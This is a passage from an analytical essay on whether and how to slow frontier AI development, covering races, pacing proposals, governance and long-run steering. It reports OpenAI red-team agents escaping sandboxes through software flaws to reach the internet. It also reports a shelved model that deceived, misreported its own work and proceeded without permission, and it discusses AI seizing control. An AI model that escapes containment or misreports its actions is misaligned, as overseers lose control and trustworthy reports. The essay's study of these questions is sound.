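### Determinism at different scales

The bus sentence is partly deterministic, since it treats progress as independent of anyone's choice but the use of AI as a matter of choice. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, the political scientist whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, notes that people mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss views they dislike. He proposes treating it as a family of claims. Some emphasise technology's autonomy, meaning how far its development escapes deliberate control, and others emphasise its power to shape society.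 A person can accept one kind of claim and reject the other. For example, someone might think that governments could have prevented social media from spreading, but that once it had spread, it was bound to change elections.

Dafoe also argues that determinists and their critics can both be right, at different scales. A historian who studies one laboratory for a year finds arguments, accidents and decisions that could have gone differently, while one who compares continents over five centuries finds that societies with better weapons and more productive economies displaced or absorbed the rest. Dafoe calls this competitive mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

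This mechanism depends on rivals and takes time. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for over two centuries, which they could do safely while few foreigners threatened them. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country rearmed within a generation. A society that gives up an advantage may therefore keep its independence for a long while. Even if Dafoe is right about the long run, a five-year delay could be possible, and that might be enough time to finish a safeguard for superintelligence.

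Bostrom's technological completion conjecture also concerns the long run. It holds, roughly, that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify when they will obtain these capabilities, in what order, or who will build the technology. It is consistent with superintelligence being developed in 2030 or in 2300. It applies only if the effort continues, and supporters of a permanent ban want to change that condition. Someone who accepts the conjecture has a reason to prepare for superintelligence, but the conjecture gives them no reason to think that this decade's companies must build it.

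### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, thinks people worried about AI dismissed the idea of slowing it down before properly considering it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that societies restrain technologies all the time, including valuable ones. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s.

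The vaccine case is strong evidence that a regulator can hold back a useful technology for decades, though a great many people may well have died as a result. Strong opposition to nuclear power in Germany reduced its use there without stopping it elsewhere. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China was building new ones.

Human genetic modification looks closer to what a global slowdown would require. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued it, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to abstain. A Chinese court sent the Chinese scientist He Jiankui to prison after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of babies. But governments find it easier to forgo benefits that would arrive long after their leaders have left office. A country that edited embryos for intelligence would wait twenty years for the first adults, while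 a company can start selling a new AI model within weeks.

Grace lists many ways to slow AI short of a world government, though she does not claim that slowing it would be easy. Researchers can refuse to work on the most dangerous projects, funders can invest elsewhere, and governments can add precautions one at a time. Her examples refute the claim that people always build a profitable technology as soon as they can. They are weaker evidence of how often restraint works, because nobody has counted its successes and failures. Failures of restraint are easier to remember, because technologies that spread have many users and those abandoned early have none.

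### What the race metaphor adds

Much of the case against slowing down describes AI development as a race, the favourite image of the industry speakers in Stone's study. A race has a finish line, a winner and competitors who all want to go the same way. The metaphor therefore makes slowing down look like losing, and makes it seem out of place to ask whether reaching the finish line would be dangerous.

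Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), distinguish the dangers of talking about a race, running one and someone winning it. Talking about a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it discourages careful discussion and cooperation and may persuade rivals to start racing. An actual race encourages developers to neglect safety and raises the risk of conflict. A winner might gain power over everyone else. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose describing AI as a shared effort for the common good instead.

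America's "missile gap" shows that a race can be based mainly on what the competitors believe about each other. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. By late 1961, American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet force was small, but the United States was already building many more missiles of its own. The Soviet Union later built more in response.

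Whether racing makes sense also depends on what the racers believe about danger. Grace contrasts an arms race with what she calls a suicide race, in which reaching the end first kills the winner too. In an invented example, two companies can each be careful or rush. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 40, since the loser also benefits from new medicines. In a catastrophe, everyone gets zero. If both companies behave alike, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that rushes against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. In the high-risk case, the chance of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful, 30% if one rushes and 50% if both do. In the low-risk case, the chances are 5%, 10% and 15%. The table shows the expected result for one company.

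| The company's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, high risk | 66.5 | 36.4 |
| Rush, high risk | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Careful, low risk | 66.5 | 46.8 |
| Rush, low risk | 79.2 | 59.5 |

When the risk is high, a company does better by being careful, whatever its rival does, but when the risk is low, it does better by rushing. The prizes and the odds of winning are the same in both cases, so a race requires both competition and a belief that rushing adds little danger. One company with that belief is enough to leave a cautious company facing a rival that rushes. Convincing evidence that the risk is high could therefore slow the companies down without a treaty.

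Believing that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic calls its existence a calculated bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. An engineer may similarly reason that her work changes little because someone else would do it. She may be right if only one engineer in a thousand thinks this way, but if most of the field does, their combined work is the reason powerful AI is coming. Amodei recognizes that the belief that doom is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, and the same reasoning applies to the belief that progress is inevitable.

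The charge that a belief is self-fulfilling has limits, because the belief can still be true for each member of the group that holds it. A depositor who joins a bank run, for example, may be right that the bank will fail. To leave her money in, she needs some assurance that the other depositors will do the same.

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, looks for principles to help people who believe they are in a justified race to tell whether racing is the best path or a "hubristic self-delusion". He notes that there were plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He left after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Someone who joins an AI company because a worse one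 might win could decide in advance what evidence would make her leave.

### The pauses of 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI repaired what they found. It resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In the following weeks, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several other weaknesses from an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits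 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

This stop shows that a leading company can interrupt its own work, though OpenAI says that doing so put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The stop was short and had a practical purpose. Engineers can repair a faulty sandbox in 11 days, but nobody claims they can make a model's aims trustworthy that quickly.

While training was still suspended, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi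 Jain, as saying that safety always involves "a trade-off".

The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned product. It is weaker evidence that a company will sacrifice its interests for safety, because customers also don't want a model that misreports its own work. Cancelling a release also doesn't slow the research behind it, because the company can keep the shelved model for its own staff and use what it learned to train the next one.

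Anthropic's delay came closer to slowing development itself. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, from November to January 2027. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic used the time to strengthen security and oversight, and that it had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. These later steps partly address Infobae's complaint in September that the only commitment Anthropic had made on its own was to let others watch it, while slowing down always depended on someone else.

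Outsiders have little way to check such delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October about a delay of more than a month. It also released new models in late September and again on 9 November, shortly before it went public. The company alone decides when it is satisfied. The blogger still believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued, and that Amodei grants in notes to his essay that they will make up part of the lost time.

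Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement, so it is not clear that investors thought a six-week pause would be ruinous. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. The pauses did not stop the industry, and it is unknown whether they slowed it overall.

### Limits that would bind everyone

Amodei accepts that voluntary steps are not enough. Among other rules, he wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable new model to improve the next generation of models. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

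To illustrate the rule, suppose one generation of AI takes 120 days to build, and each new generation builds its successor in half the time. Without any wait, the tenth generation is ready after 240 days. A 14-day wait between generations postpones it to about one year, and a 60-day wait to a little over two years. A 60-day wait allows about six generations a year at most, however fast the machines become. The rule does not limit how large an improvement each generation brings.

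OpenAI's leaders prefer limits on capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on a common limit and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with lower scores meaning better prediction. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% (*e*<sup>−0.91</sup> ≈ 0.40). Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, where the probability is about 50%, though he doesn't know what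 they will be.

A common limit works only if all models are measured the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's models divide words into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models each give the word "unstoppable" a probability of one in eight. If one treats it as a single token, its score is ln 8, or 2.08. If the other divides it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its score is ln 2, or 0.69. The two predict equally well, but only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Measuring per character instead of per token would fix this, but it would not account for training after the pretraining stage, which Exame mentions can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier.

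On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed limits of this kind. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Still, the leaders of two rival companies had asked for shared restraint on the same day, which weakens the claim that coordination is hopeless. In early December 2026, neither proposal was law or a binding agreement, and President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China.

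### No slowdown, or a full halt

The best reason to oppose a slowdown is what people lose by waiting. Amodei writes in his own call for pacing that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Bostrom's timing model counts such deaths, and the investor Marc Andreessen, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calls deaths that faster AI development could have prevented a form of murder. This assumes that faster development would not cause more deaths than it prevented, which is the point in dispute.

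Others fear the people who would enforce the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is a single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He adds that rules only the richest companies can afford to follow would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei had partly anticipated this in June, when he asked that the power to block models be limited to four specific risks and protected against political favouritism. How well that protection works would depend on the courts and legislatures behind it.

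Supporters of a full halt think pacing concedes too much. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, so in their view slowing down would do little except delay that outcome. A halt might also be easier to enforce. Inspectors would need to find data centres and check them for large training runs, whereas under pacing they would have to judge how dangerous each model is, including models that may behave well only during tests. The main difficulty is how long a halt would have to last. As methods improve, fewer computers could train the same model, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites.

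Amodei's proposals could lead to a halt, although he does not ask for one. According to Mynavi News, he wants authorities to be able to block the training or use of models above a certain capability if the models fail to meet matching safety standards. This rule would delay developers until they met the standard, and if nobody could meet it, the rule would stop them for as long as the authorities refused to lower it.

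## Agency: who is meant by "we"

Plato used a ship to discuss who should rule long before anyone compared AI to one. In *The Republic*, Socrates describes a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than his crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer. None of them has learned how, but they insist it can't be taught and are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says it can. They drug the captain, seize the ship and eat its stores. They praise as a pilot any sailor who helps them, and they call the man who studies the seasons, stars and winds a useless star-gazer.

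Socrates tells this story because his friend Adeimantus has complained that philosophers are no use to their cities. Socrates agrees, but blames the people who refuse to use them. He adds that a pilot should not beg sailors to obey him, just as sick people go to the doctor rather than the doctor going to them.

Plato assumes that ruling, like navigation, is a skill few people have, and that whoever has it should steer whether or not the others like it. The philosopher David Keyt, in *Plato and the Ship of State*, points out that the ship is an argument as well as an illustration, since a well-run ship stands for Plato's ideal city. Keyt thinks the comparison fails on how a steersman gets the job and where his authority comes from. On an ordinary voyage, an owner hires the steersman and can dismiss him, and the passengers have paid to reach a port they chose. Plato's philosophers rule because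 of what they know, not because anyone hired them or chose the destination.

The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) divides Plato's argument into three claims: political questions have true answers, some citizens know more of those answers than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them authority over the rest. The philosopher David Estlund accepts the first two claims but rejects the third. A dietitian may know better than her relatives what they should eat, but they can still refuse to let her decide.

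In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund uses religion to test the claim that being right is enough to justify ruling. If it were, deciding whether Catholics had a right to rule would only require deciding whether Catholicism was correct, and if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide that. He concludes that expertise can justify power only when a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, including many who are mistaken about other things. He doubts that any group of supposed political experts would meet this standard, because reasonable people can suspect that education brings biases nobody has thought to check for.

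AI researchers would also have trouble with this test. They disagree about whether advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, and many of them own shares in the companies that build it. An engineer may also know better than anyone how a model behaves, but that knowledge does not settle how much risk other people should accept to get a cure for cancer sooner.

The philosopher Anne Jeffrey defends a compromise between rule by experts and rule by citizens. In this system, which she calls limited epistocracy, expert institutions hold power in their own fields but must leave citizens several workable options. In AI policy, a panel of experts might report the effects it expects from waiting periods of 14, 60 and 90 days between generations of models, and a legislature would choose one. Citizens would have a real choice among these options, but the panel could still leave out others, such as a ban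 or no waiting period.

### One word, several groups

English speakers can talk about the transition to advanced AI for years without specifying whether "we" includes the listener. An Indonesian translator has to choose between *kita*, which includes the listener, and *kami*, which doesn't.

In his November essay, Amodei uses "we" for at least three groups in two consecutive sentences. When he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he means the democracies, or perhaps only the United States. A few words later, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" can only be a promise by Anthropic. In the next sentence, the "we" who need to steer and slow down could be the AI industry or everyone alive.

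His June essay has the same problem. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we now, globally and collectively" need to activate a slow policy apparatus, but he mostly discusses American federal law. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observes that he frames cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. His "we" therefore includes Chinese officials, although the cooperation he describes leaves them out.

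The meaning of "We can delay advanced AI by a year" depends heavily on who "we" refers to. The table replaces "we" with five possible groups.

| Who "we" are | Whether they can delay advanced AI by a year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably not. It can delay its own models, but its American rivals are only a few months away |
| The United States | At home, yes, if Congress passes a law. If Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and keep their speed, the world gains only 6 to 12 months |
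| An alliance of democracies | More likely, since its members could also withhold chips from China, but no such alliance has agreed to a delay |
| The American public | Only indirectly, by electing people who would pass the law |
| Humanity | Yes, if everyone stopped, but nobody can make that decision for everyone |

The last row uses "can" to mean both that a group has the combined strength to do something and that it is organized to do it. Six friends may be strong enough to lift a piano, but they need one of them to count to three so that they lift together. Humanity has the combined strength to delay AI, but no one to coordinate the effort. A group can act as an agent when it has some way of reaching a decision and getting its members to carry it out. Companies and governments have this, while a public has it only through its institutions.

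A speaker may still have a good reason to say "we" when no such agent exists. The US Constitution that 39 delegates signed in 1787 began "We the People", although the people had not yet agreed to it and most of them, including women and the enslaved, would have no vote on it. State conventions then debated and ratified it. The phrase was partly an invitation to form the group it named. Talk of what "we" must do about AI can work the same way, provided the people the speaker includes get a chance to refuse.

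### The Choice Transition

In *The Choice Transition*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas considered whether any group could gain lasting control over history. They published it on Cotton-Barratt's blog, *Strange Cities*, on 18 November 2024. Douglas later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas begin with the forces that have shaped the world, and judge a force's importance by how much of a good explanation of the world it would take up. Ten billion years ago that explanation would have been about physics, ten million years ago mostly about biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago largely about culture. Each force gave rise to the next without foresight, and the two authors call such forces blind. Early culture was nearly as blind as evolution. People copied whatever seemed to work, so they made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

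People can look ahead, but they steer well only on small and medium scales, as when they plan a building or vaccinate a country. On larger scales, what happens depends mostly on old choices that have become hard to change, such as legal systems, and on the results of drift, such as factory farming, which many people find repugnant. Natural limits also matter, including the need to eat and the difficulty of reaching other planets.

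Cotton-Barratt and Douglas define deliberate steering as effort on behalf of large-scale preferences by someone farsighted enough to anticipate how future forces will interact. The Choice Transition is the process by which such steering becomes the dominant influence on which major forces arise, including any that arise among the steerers. The steerers need not control everything. A sufficiently robust ideology could in principle have brought about the transition before the Industrial Revolution, even though no one could control storms or disease. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think the change would probably be permanent, because steerers who can stop a rival force from emerging can also protect their own position.

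Besides power, the steerers need foresight, concern for the long term and the ability to coordinate. Foresight and concern may not be enough without coordination. For example, doctors have predicted antibiotic resistance for decades and most people would like to prevent it, but each farmer and patient still gains by using the drugs now.

AI could affect these conditions in six ways. It could improve foresight by helping people understand the distant effects of their actions. It could also make coordination easier. For example, two AI companies might each be willing to pause if they knew the other had no secret lead, but neither will open its records to a competitor. An AI inspector could read both sets of records, report only whether the conditions for a pause hold, and then be deleted along with any secrets it has learned.

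AI could also concentrate power. A project that pulls far ahead might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Past dictators needed governors and generals who might disobey, but a small group with capable AI systems could run a large territory without deputies it does not trust. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas remark that coordination would become easier if job losses to AI hollowed out the middle classes and concentrated power. That is true, but a world could then satisfy the condition simply because fewer people had to agree.

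AI systems could also do the steering themselves, either because people gave them the job or because the systems seized it. Some mixtures of human and machine control are hard to classify. For example, a company's directors might ask an AI system for three strategies each year and choose one. They would make every final decision, but after ten years they might never have considered a plan that the system did not write. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that some such combinations would be a new kind of steering entity, which neither "the directors" nor "the AI" quite describes.

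Competition could instead leave no one able to steer, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes. A company today can spend some of its profits on what its owners and employees value, partly because its rivals cannot expand quickly and their staff have consciences too. Rivals run by AI might not be limited in either way. The sixth effect is speed. Automated research could bring all these changes about quickly, leaving some people bewildered while others completed the transition.

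A Choice Transition doesn't require a single ruler. Many people with different aims could bring one about if they were good at foreseeing trouble and at agreeing to avoid outcomes that none of them wanted, even if they made most decisions individually. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think a liberal democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate would be compatible with this. An immortal dictator, a single AI or a coalition of AI systems would also be compatible with it. They ask whether "someone (us?)" could change the way history works, which leaves open who that would be. A person could therefore know that a Choice Transition had taken place without knowing whether she had any say in it.

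Their best guess is that some agent will very likely achieve this eventually. One reader replied that this underestimates the difficulty, because the forces are mostly forms of competition, and the steerers would have to control every kind of competition forever, even within their own decision-making. Learning may also depend on trying many things and keeping what works, which would let unchosen forces back in. A defender could answer that the steerers only have to control the major forces. But permanent control would still be hard to keep. If the steerers had a 0.1% chance of losing control each year, they would have about a 37% chance of keeping it for a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of keeping it for five thousand.

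### Who should set the pace

The dispute that followed Amodei's call for pacing in September 2026 was largely about who would do it. The three steps in his plan involve different actors. A single company can admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones. The "we" in the title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, covers all of these actors.

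Five days later, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication at George Washington University, objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He believes Amodei is sincere but argues that the concern comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In his view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

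Karpf concentrates on the evaluators who would work inside Anthropic, whom Amodei had compared to bank supervisors. Karpf answers that banks have supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for one of those jobs, while an evaluator who earns as much will depend on money from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which in 2000 earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

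Other critics share his doubts about independence. METR, the evaluator Amodei named, says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* replies that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Amodei's sister. These ties do not show that METR has softened any finding. Its unflattering investigation of OpenAI's agents, published in August, is a poor test of how it would treat Anthropic, because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival.

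Karpf's description of Amodei's position is partly unfair. The September essay already called on governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, and it described regulating all the leading American companies as the most effective method of pacing. Amodei's November legislative proposals go further. Amodei's June policy framework would also require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* also says that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules.

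Legislation answers the enforcement part of Karpf's objection, but how well it answers the rest depends on the details. Under the Frontier Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, the Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess the largest developers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a partisan newsletter, this would apply only to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. The bill has rules on conflicts of interest, and a congressional watchdog would check the assessors' independence every year. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

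A law can also create an evaluator with little power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses a deadline, the developer may release its model. For example, if the deadline is 30 days and the centre has two teams that each take 30 days to evaluate a model, three of five models submitted on the same day can be released before the centre has tested them. Even supervisors with legal powers can fail. The Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when the bank collapsed in 2023.

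Several members of Congress wanted more than evaluators. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna accused AI leaders of acting like priests who speak Latin to keep everyone else in the dark. Plato's sailors mock an expert who could save them, but Khanna thinks the experts exaggerate how difficult their subject is so that they can stay in control. He asked Amodei to state his own probability of doom, and called for criminal penalties and a ban on AI that improves itself. Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligence, and that after the November essay Casar wrote that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

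### How Washington and Beijing answered

President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on 14 September. In a post that WLRN quotes, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had said the day before that Congress could not rush AI legislation.

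Trump predicted that the rules would ruin the companies, while The American Conservative predicts that they would create a cartel and enrich Anthropic. Both effects are possible if regulation shrinks an industry but protects its leader. Suppose AI companies would earn $100 billion in total profit without regulation, with 40% going to the leader. If regulation cut the total to $70 billion but drove out enough competitors to raise the leader's share to 65%, the leader would earn $45.5 billion instead of $40 billion. Whether Amodei's proposals would have this effect depends largely on the thresholds. Rules like the Frontier Act's, which exempt smaller companies from the most expensive duties, make this outcome less likely.

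The American government did take some steps. Later in September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to the evaluators, as Amodei notes in his November essay. The accord was voluntary, however, and the Associated Press headline *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the arrangement that Karpf had warned against. By 1 December, Congress had not adopted Amodei's plan, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

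The Chinese newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb the country's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper, so its opinion is a clue to official thinking but not a government decision. Beijing's part in the hotline suggests it was willing to cooperate on accidents.

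The accusation has some basis in what Amodei wrote. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips, and he offers pacing as a way to gain time without giving up America's lead. A Chinese reader can reasonably conclude that he is asking both countries to slow down and China to stay behind. An American official can reply that China could benefit from fewer accidents even if it remained second. The official may be right, but would still be treating China as a beneficiary of the plan with little say in it.

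### One ship, unequal passengers

The ship metaphor implies that everyone aboard shares the same fate, which isn't guaranteed even on a real ship. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, about 60% of first-class passengers survived, compared with only about 25% of those in third class.

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, begins *Who's Driving Innovation?* (2020) with the death of Elaine Herzberg. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had not agreed to be part of the test. Stilgoe argues that innovators tend to dwell on a technology's benefits and neglect its risks and injustices, and that self-driving cars are less inevitable than their promoters suggest. He wants governments and companies to steer innovation together in the public interest, so that people who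 usually lose out get more of the benefits.

His example of a pedestrian shows that the ship metaphor leaves out bystanders. A village whose water supply runs low after a data centre opens nearby is more like Herzberg than like a passenger. So is a small hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack carried out with an AI model it never used.

The gains are unequal too. Helena's *Charting a Third Way for AI* describes "extraction" as a more immediate danger than extinction. Companies train their systems on the knowledge and creative work of society as a whole but receive most of the value. People also differ in how easily they can move what they have invested into something else. An early investor in Anthropic can eventually sell her shares and buy farmland, but an illustrator has no way to sell the skill she spent twenty years learning.

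People who worry about human extinction have a good reply. If superintelligence kills everyone, investors will die along with illustrators, and owning farmland will not help. Everyone shares that risk, so the ship is a better metaphor for extinction than for unemployment or cybercrime. But the reply covers fewer dangers than it may seem to, since an engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would probably kill more people in countries with few hospitals.

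A risk that everyone shares equally can be worth taking for some people and not for others. Suppose two people each have 40 years left to live, and launching superintelligence has a 5% chance of killing everyone. One of them can afford the best clinics, where new medicine developed after a successful launch would give her 20 more years. Her life expectancy rises from 40 years to 57 (0.95 × 60). The other lives far from any clinic and would gain only one year, so his falls to just under 39 (0.95 × 41). Bostrom avoids this conflict in his timing model by assuming that the new medicine reaches everyone.

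Cheap and widely available medicine would bring the two people's interests closer together, and people who favour an early launch could make it a condition of launching. Until someone guarantees it, the second person has a reason to object that the first doesn't. He can't leave the ship either, which strengthens his claim to a say in where it goes.

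## Control: whether the long-run future should be steered at all

People in later centuries will live with whatever course people set today, but they cannot vote on it. Some critics think nobody should try to steer that far ahead. They argue that nobody can do it well, and that it would be morally wrong even for someone who could.

One objection to steering history is that people know too little about the future, and another is that the choice belongs to those who will live in it. AI that improves foresight would answer the first objection but make the second more serious. Parents who chose their daughter's career on the day she was born would face the same two objections. They couldn't know what she would be good at or which careers would still exist, and the choice would be hers however well they guessed. Better information would reduce their ignorance, but it would also let them manage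 her much more closely.

### What a planner cannot know

The best-known form of the practical objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who was writing about economies. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) grants that someone who knew everyone's wants and all the available means could work out the best use of resources by logic alone, but argues that nobody knows all this. The knowledge is scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. Much of it concerns a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. A central authority can't get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences may matter.

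Prices provide some of the coordination that a central planner otherwise would. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Hayek thought the dispute was about who should plan, not whether to plan at all, and he saw three options: one authority, many separate people or organised industries. He called planning by organised industries monopoly and remarked that few people like it when they see it. AI companies that agreed among themselves on a common pace would come close to this kind of planning.

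Suppose a health ministry decides which hospital jobs AI systems may do. It can look up how many receptionists the country has, but it doesn't know that in one clinic the receptionist is the one who notices when an elderly patient has stopped eating. The nurses there do know, so Hayek would leave the decision to them.

Hayek's argument is much weaker against a rule about dangerous models. Whether a model can help design a virus is mostly a scientific question, and Hayek accepts that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. Prices also leave out harm to outsiders. The price of AI chips rises when many companies want them, but not because one buyer is about to train a model that could kill people who had no part in the sale.

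Even with AI, a central planner might still not be able to collect all the scattered knowledge. A system that could read every till and calendar would have more information than the statisticians of 1945, but the clinic's staff would have AI too, and would keep finding new uses for it that the planner had to learn about. People also discover some of their wants only by choosing, so part of the knowledge doesn't exist until they act.

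### Scott's forests and villages

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes large planning schemes that went badly. German foresters replaced mixed woods with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, because officials could easily count and value the timber. The first crop grew very well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and wildlife that kept the soil healthy. In Tanzania in the 1970s, the government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from land they knew how to farm.

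Scott thinks the worst disasters of state planning need four things together: a simplified official picture of society, great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He contrasts the planners' knowledge with *mētis*, a Greek word for the practical skill that comes from experience. In one of his examples, a captain crosses an ocean using general rules, but at the harbour hands the ship to a local pilot who knows the port's currents and sandbanks. Nobody has this kind of local knowledge of a transition to advanced AI, so even the most skilled navigator would have no pilot to call on.

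Scott chose his cases because they failed, but a worldwide campaign using standard vaccines and systematic records of outbreaks eradicated smallpox and permanently changed the long-run future. The campaign had a narrow goal, and its staff could see within weeks whether they had stopped an outbreak. Scott advises taking small steps, preferring reversible ones, and expecting surprises. He adds that large companies simplify the world as states do, so his advice also applies to a firm that sells one AI tutor to fifty countries.

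### The Collingridge dilemma

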